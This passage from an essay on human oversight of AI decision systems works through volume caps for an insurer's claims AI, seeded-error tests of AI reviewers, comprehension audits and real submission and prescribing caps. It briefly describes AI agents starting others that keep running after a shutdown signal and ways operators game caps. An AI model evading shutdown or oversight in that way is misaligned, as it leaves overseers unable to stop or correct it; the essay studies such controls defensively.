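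Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without human labels. The tester shows two models a statement and its opposite, separately. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. An insurer could ask whether a policy covers a particular leak and, separately, whether the policy excludes that leak. But if both models consistently give the same wrong answer, this check misses the error, so a person still has to read the policy.

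### Checking the checker

AI reviewers can be useful without being perfect. The insurer's staff can check only a small share of its claims, while an AI reviewer can check them all. One that catches 80% of errors would find far more of them than the staff can alone. Meta says that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its human moderators.

Naito objects that a fallible verifier must also be verified, and that a person who approves decisions on the word of an unverified AI is certifying something nobody has reviewed. A third AI added to check the second would need verifying too. But people can measure the error rate of the whole system by reviewing a random sample of its final decisions, however many AIs it contains, so measuring average quality doesn't require an endless chain of checkers. The objection is stronger for decisions that need review before they take effect, because a later sample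 can't catch errors in time.

The sample alone contains too few errors to measure the AI reviewer's detection rate well. People will find about 22 errors in 3,000 random claims, and if an AI reviewer catches 80% of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. Seeded errors give a better measure, and the insurer can run thousands of them through an AI reviewer without using anyone's time. Using real past mistakes matters even more here than in tests of people, because an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors the claims AI makes.

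The insurer also has to repeat these tests whenever either model changes. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse. Analysts noticed because the drop was so large. If an upgrade had made the judge more lenient and raised the rate from 97% to 99%, they might have thought the product had improved. Dobi and colleagues use fixed model versions where possible and send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

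Someone at the insurer must have the authority to switch off the AI reviewer when it fails these tests, and must answer for the decisions it let through. The AI reviewer can also relieve only part of the team's workload, because 2,000 of the team's 2,400 hours go to prior review and appeals, where claimants need a human to make the decision.

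## Setting a volume cap and acting when it is reached

Prior reviews and appeals increase with the number of claims, so each extra claim leaves the insurer's reviewers slightly less time for audits. The volume cap is the largest number of claims that still leaves them enough time for the audit.

### Calculating the cap

Prior reviews and appeals take 2,000 hours at a million claims a month, so at x million claims they take 2,000x hours, and 2,400 − 2,000x are left. Auditors check ten claims an hour, so they can audit

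n = 10 × (2,400 − 2,000x) = 24,000 − 20,000x

claims. At 1.2 million claims a month, they would have no time to audit anything.

Suppose the insurer tolerates serious errors in at most 0.1% of claims. With a detection rate of 0.75, it needs 4,000 audits that find no serious errors, so

24,000 − 20,000x ≥ 4,000

which gives x ≤ 1. The cap is 1,000,000 claims a month.

If the insurer instead tolerates at most 300 serious errors a month, the audit has to grow with volume. The earlier limit for a clean audit, N ≤ n × s × H / 3, becomes

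1,000,000x ≤ (24,000 − 20,000x) × 0.75 × 300 / 3

1,000,000x ≤ 1,800,000 − 1,500,000x

which gives x ≤ 0.72. The cap is 720,000 claims, with 1,440 hours for prior reviews and appeals and 960 for audits.

Under the rate tolerance, the audit takes 400 hours at any volume, and the cap depends on how quickly prior reviews and appeals use up the other 2,000 hours. Under the count tolerance, each claim adds an average of 7.2 seconds of prior review and appeals and 4.8 seconds of auditing. At 12 seconds a claim, the cap for 2,400 hours is 720,000 claims. Both caps are at least 30 times the 24,000 claims the team could check one by one.

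The caps change when the inputs do:

| What changes | Cap with a rate tolerance of 0.1% | Cap with a count tolerance of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Detection rate falls to 0.5 | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Appeals double | 667,000 | 554,000 |
| Both of these | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Four of the 20 reviewers leave | 760,000 | 576,000 |
| Audit allows one serious error | 884,000 | 584,000 |

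Doubling the appeals lowers both caps more than the worse detection rate does. The insurer can check a sample of ordinary decisions, but it has to answer every appeal.

This kind of cap rewards the insurer for improving its AI. If better decisions cut appeals by a quarter, the cap under the rate tolerance would rise to about 1.14 million claims. Making it harder to appeal would raise the cap too, so whoever enforces it should also sample denials that nobody appealed.

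All but the last row of the table apply only if auditors find no serious errors, which is unlikely even with a good AI. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.02%, the AI makes about 144 a month at 720,000 claims, fewer than half of the 300 allowed. But 9,600 audits would find no serious errors in only about 24% of months.

One remedy is to judge the audits over three months. Under the rate tolerance, the insurer would then have 12,000 audits and could allow three serious errors. An AI with a true rate of 0.02% would pass about 89% of the time, compared with 55% for a single month. The cap would stay at a million claims, but the insurer would take longer to notice if its AI got worse, and the method works only if the AI doesn't change during the three months.

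The insurer also needs spare review capacity. Many claimants appeal weeks after a decision, so a busy month adds to the workload in later months. Auditors finish checking claims after the AI has decided them, so this month's audit can set only next month's cap. If the insurer wants to reserve 100 hours a month for doubtful claims, the caps fall to 950,000 and 690,000, unless stratified sampling makes up for the smaller audit.

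### Slowing, pausing or hiring

Reid and colleagues give three remedies for overload: slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents, or adding reviewers. These suit different situations.

Slowing the system works for a temporary surge. If 800,000 claims arrive in the month after a storm and the cap is 720,000 a month, 80,000 have to wait. The insurer can clear them the next month if only 640,000 new claims arrive. If 800,000 arrive every month, the backlog will grow by 80,000 a month as long as the cap stays the same.

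Pausing works when some of the decisions are optional for the insurer. Suppose it also uses the AI to search old claims for overpayments, which accounts for 100,000 decisions a month. It can pause this search without making any claimant wait.

If the insurer permanently needs to decide a million claims a month under the count tolerance, it should hire more reviewers. At 12 seconds a claim, it needs 3,333 hours of review a month, or 28 reviewers, eight more than it has. Deciding the 280,000 claims above the cap by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take nearly 780 clerks. Because recruiting and training eight reviewers takes time, the insurer should start before it reaches the cap.

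Reid and colleagues recommend anticipating overload by tracking how long requests have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each, how often they override the system and how many seeded errors they catch. They warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through, so an operator that waits for a serious error will probably act too late.

Somebody also needs the power to act when the cap is reached. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, take away its access to tools, undo actions that haven't yet taken effect and switch the work to manual. Stopping an agent can be hard because it may have started others that keep running after it stops. The report recommends passing the shutdown signal on to those agents, giving every agent a time limit, and capping how many can run at once.

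### Stopping work that people don't understand

Counting decisions works poorly for AI research, because one contribution may consist of hundreds of software changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would instead stop work that the people responsible can't explain.

In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a long but simple change may need few. The drop in comments per line on the other changes also suggests that AI-written code isn't the whole explanation.

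A few audits can reveal widespread ignorance. If people would fail on a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, and 17 would find no failures about 42% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well as sample at random.

They also try to prevent delay and cramming. Contributors get little notice of the meeting, and if it doesn't happen in time, their work is paused until it does. An appeal doesn't lift the restrictions.

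Bodkin and colleagues say that their untested grading standards need refinement, and they propose starting with a pilot that wouldn't require the developer to stop anything. A team's understanding is also harder to grade than an insurance claim, so two auditors might well disagree about whether the team had passed. But the threat of an audit would give a developer a reason to produce no more work than its staff could follow, without anyone setting a numerical cap.

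### When volume keeps growing

Hiring buys surprisingly little time if volume grows by a fixed percentage each year. Naito shows that multiplying capacity by k postpones overload by

ln k / ln(1 + g)

years, where g is the yearly growth in the review work, if capacity doesn't grow otherwise. At 30% growth, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years. Even permanently removing 95% of the work buys only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would make the doubled capacity last about five years.

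The insurer could decide slightly more claims under its rate tolerance, because the audit doesn't have to grow. With 40 reviewers it could decide 2.2 million claims, a volume it would reach after three years of 30% growth.

Naito's calculation is correct, but overload never comes if review capacity grows by the same percentage as the review work. Naito doubts that institutions can expand their trained staff as fast as AI output. For the insurer, expanding that fast seems quite feasible, because each new policy brings in a premium. At the earlier cost of $4 for six minutes, its 2,400 hours of review cost $96,000 a month, or just under ten cents a claim. Clinicians cost more, but even at five times the price, review would cost less than 50 cents a claim. A patent office or a journal run by volunteers has no such income from each extra reader or submission, although the patent office does charge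 fees.

Naito designed *Flow-by-Flow* for institutions of that kind, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting cheap. It has three parts:

1. A score estimates the work in each submission from things that a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references.
2. A cap limits the hours that reviewers spend, for example to 100 a week, and unfinished work carries over.
3. People who submit unusually many or unusually complex items must pay a cost for each one in their own time, such as waiting at an office that checks their identity.

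Nobody judges a submission's quality before it reaches a reviewer, because doing so would either take up reviewers' time or rely on another fallible AI.

In Naito's simulations, overload begins after a median of eight years with the full design and five with extra hiring alone, a median gain of three years. The result depends heavily on untested assumptions. Naito assumes that the score at first removes between 50% and 95% of the work, and that submitters take between 5 and 50 years to learn to get round it. If they take less than about six years, the design usually does no better than hiring alone. Naito concedes that they might learn in one or two years, since AI is good at rewriting a text to fit a limit.

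A limit on how many items each identified person may submit is the simplest part and the more reliable one. In Naito's model, it never does worse than hiring alone, as long as running it takes no resources from review. In fields growing by 50% to 100% a year, it delays overload by a median of three years.

In the median simulation, about half of demand exceeds capacity by year ten even with the full design, compared with 82% with hiring alone. The institution would have to turn away the excess submissions or leave them in a queue. The cap protects reviewers from overload but can't stop the backlog from growing.

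*Flow-by-Flow* does not cover the insurer's own AI, because the insurer chooses how many claims the AI decides. But the insurer's customers and their hospitals resemble Naito's submitters. If they used chatbots to write appeals, the number of appeals could double without any change in the AI's decisions, and the cap under the rate tolerance would fall by a third.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

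arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, introduced such a limit on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the reason. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support requests. Volunteer moderators used to restrain the few people who submitted unusually often, but AI has made such output common. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

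Each person may now submit at most two papers a month across all fields, and have at most three active at a time. A rejected paper still counts because a moderator has already spent time on it, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. This makes sense for a limit meant to protect review capacity, since a bad paper can take as long to check as a good one.

Total submissions to arXiv haven't fallen so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. If submissions had kept doubling every two years, September's total would have grown to about 41,500 in October. One month is too little to judge by, and conference deadlines can make some months busier, but there is no sign yet that the cap has had a large effect.

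A limit on each person doesn't cap the total number of papers. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach 42,000, and more people may start submitting. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can also get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that "human bandwidth" now determines how much science enters the record, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. A researcher who gets from question to result in days would have to wait weeks to post it. This delay is a real drawback, and a flat limit of two imposes it on careful and careless authors alike. But if arXiv accepted everything, moderators would have less time for each paper, and readers would have to do more of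 the sorting.

SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, tried a different kind of limit. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to ease the pressure on moderators and give it time to write a policy. This resembles Reid and colleagues' advice to pause low-priority work, except that SocArXiv chose what to pause by topic. Researchers it turned away could still post their papers elsewhere, but a claimant usually can't take a claim elsewhere.

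### Utah's staged prescribing

Utah lets some medical AI prescribe and relaxes human review as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state has approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil (2026) adds in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

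If the physician catches every error and finds none in the first 100 cases, the AI's error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. If the physician catches only 75% of errors, as the insurer's reviewers did, the bounds are 4% and 0.8%. These bounds may be good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but they would be poor evidence for a drug that kills one in 200 patients who are wrongly prescribed it. The AI might prescribe that drug wrongly to everyone with a certain rare condition, and the first 500 patients might include nobody who has it.

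Utah's earlier pilot has higher stakes. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter first stage, in which physicians review 250 renewals for each class of drug before moving to a random sample of about 10%.

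The difference between these accounts matters. If there were 250 patients in total, physicians would see only one or two renewals for the average drug, whereas with 250 per class they could bound each class's error rate separately at about 1.2%.

Checking a tenth of all renewals also caps their volume. If physicians have time to check 1,000 renewals a month, the AI can issue at most 10,000. A weekly sample of fixed size would not limit Nolla's volume in this way.

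The first stage already controls how fast such a system can grow. Doctronic's results for the first five months came from a small number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes doctors as still involved in every renewal. The AI generally agreed with the company's own physicians, so Utah has started an independent review. An insurer could use similar stages for each new type of claim, though it should base the number of cases on the error rate it needs to rule out.

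### People who have to wait

The most serious objection to a cap is that it harms people whose cases fall outside it. Naito replies that a right to submit a case isn't a right to have it processed immediately. Hospitals, for example, treat everyone but see the most urgent patients first. Without a cap, an overloaded institution still rations its attention, because it reviews every case badly.

This reply works better for patents than for insurance. An inventor keeps the original filing date while waiting, but a claimant may need the money for this month's rent. Naito accepts that some cases need priority and that the law often requires decisions within a reasonable time.

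The insurer rarely needs to leave people unserved, because it can hire eight reviewers for less than $40,000 a month. While it recruits them, staff can decide some of the excess claims by hand, starting with the most urgent. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people anyway, so that they keep up their skills.

If an operator can't find reviewers, as might happen with a rare medical specialty, it has to choose between longer waits and weaker checks. Temporarily raising the cap may do less harm than a long queue. The operator should publish the decision and set an end date for the increase, or the exception will easily become permanent.

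### Competitors that don't cap

An insurer with a cap might lose business to rivals without one, depending on what the cap costs. A rival that does no human review saves about ten cents a claim, a very small advantage when the average claim is $800. But if the insurer can't hire more reviewers and has to turn away 28% of its claims, it could lose those customers to a company that checks less carefully, and the cap would have made claimants worse off.

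For this reason, a cap works best when it applies to the whole market. Naito notes that patent applicants could move to a country that doesn't limit them. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to tempt AI developers to weaken their audits, and consider an external mandate the strongest protection. The pressure is probably greater in AI development than in insurance, because a developer that stops work may fall months behind its competitors and cannot cheaply hire more people who understand the research.

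### Faster reviews and smaller counts

Managers can raise a cap on paper by making reviewers work faster. If they halve the time for prior reviews and appeals, a million claims will need only 1,000 hours of this work, and the cap under the rate tolerance will double to two million. The audit wouldn't directly reveal that reviews were rushed, because claims that need prior review make up only 0.5% of a random sample.

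The insurer should measure the detection rate separately for prior reviews and for audits, at the pace reviewers normally work. It could require reviewers to catch, say, 75% of the errors seeded among prior reviews, and lower the cap if they don't. Auditors need the same check. In the earlier example, reviewers who spent three minutes on each claim caught 45% of seeded errors. If the insurer cut audits to three minutes and still assumed that auditors caught 75%, it would calculate an upper bound of 0.1% for serious errors when the correct figure was 0.17%.

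Operators can also stay under a cap by changing what they count as a decision. An insurer could combine ten bills from one patient into a single "decision", or call the AI's denial a recommendation and have a clerk approve it within seconds. Patent applicants have responded to fees on claims in similar ways. A study cited by Naito found that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In systems that charge for claims but not for length, applications have grown longer for two decades.

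arXiv has the opposite problem. 闻乐 reports that it receives many "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several. Its limit discourages slicing, but it may encourage longer papers that take more time to check.

Naito's score is meant to make this kind of evasion harder. It divides each count by the median for the field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Without the minimum of 1, the second application would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and an applicant could hide a large number of claims by writing very little about each.

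A simpler remedy is for the insurer to count every payment, denial or delay that affects a claimant, whatever the software is called. It should leave a decision out of the count only if a person had the time and information to decide it properly. It makes sense to base the cap on measured review hours as well as the number of claims, because combining ten bills into one decision doesn't make them quicker to check.

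### Liability and fees

Some people would rather make operators pay for their errors and let them choose how many decisions their AI makes. An insurer that had to compensate everyone it wronged would have a good reason to check its decisions, and no regulator would have to guess the right number of reviewers.

But most people don't complain. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 serious errors a month, each costing a claimant $10,000, but only one in ten of those claimants asks for compensation. The insurer then pays $1 million for $10 million of harm. A court could multiply the damages by ten, but only if an audit had first estimated how many errors go unreported.

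arXiv's experience with penalties is similar. Earlier in 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they haven't checked, according to TechSpot. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that staff could enforce such rules on so many papers. A penalty deters few people if nobody has time to find the offence.

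A regulator could combine liability with an audit by requiring the insurer to set aside enough money to compensate the largest plausible number of serious errors. This suits only harm that money can repair. With a million claims and 4,000 clean audits, that number is 1,000, and the insurer would set aside $10 million. With 8,000 clean audits, it would set aside $5 million, and the extra 400 hours of review would cost only $16,000. The insurer could then exceed its cap only by paying for more audits or holding more money.

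Naito thinks a fee for each submission works more like a tax than a limit. Rich submitters would pay it and carry on, and a fee high enough to stop them would exclude many others. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore makes people wait instead of pay, but Naito admits that waiting is hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, and doesn't recommend the approach as it stands.

A fee is more useful when it pays for review. If a regulator charged the insurer ten cents a claim and spent the money on independent reviewers, review capacity would grow with volume. The insurer would have no reason to keep the team small, and someone else would decide whether the reviewers were working too fast.

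### Who could set and verify a cap

The insurer can set its own cap immediately and has the best data, but it also profits from a high cap. Reid and colleagues leave the limit to the organisation that runs the system. This seems reasonable for low-risk work, but it poorly protects claimants, whose interests conflict with the insurer's.

Naito expects journals and private platforms to be the first to limit submissions, because they don't need new laws. Public bodies face more legal obstacles. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule allowing 25 claims per application as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

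Utah has a more promising arrangement, which Fierce Healthcare reports gives approved companies temporary permission to operate under special rules for one to three years. The state can make review a condition of that permission and tighten the terms before renewing it. An insurance regulator could use licences in the same way. The regulator would probably do better to set the tolerance and the method of calculation than a number of claims, so that an insurer could raise its own cap by hiring reviewers or improving its AI.

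To check the result, an outside auditor would need to verify a few inputs:

- Volume, by comparing the AI's logs with the payments and letters that customers received.
- Hours, from staff schedules and from how long reviewers had each file open.
- The detection rate, from errors that the auditor seeds without telling the insurer which claims they are in.
- The audit results, by drawing the random sample itself and checking some of the claims again.

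Rechecking 200 of the 4,000 audited claims would take about 20 hours a month. If the auditor found many errors that the insurer's staff had missed, the regulator could lower s in the calculation, which would lower the cap.

The auditor has to be independent too. Bodkin and colleagues warn that auditors may be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access, and prefer a system in which the company doesn't choose its auditor. They also want a separate board to check the auditors' work and hear appeals. Frontier AI still has few qualified auditors and only a handful of companies to hire them, so independence will be harder to achieve there than in insurance.
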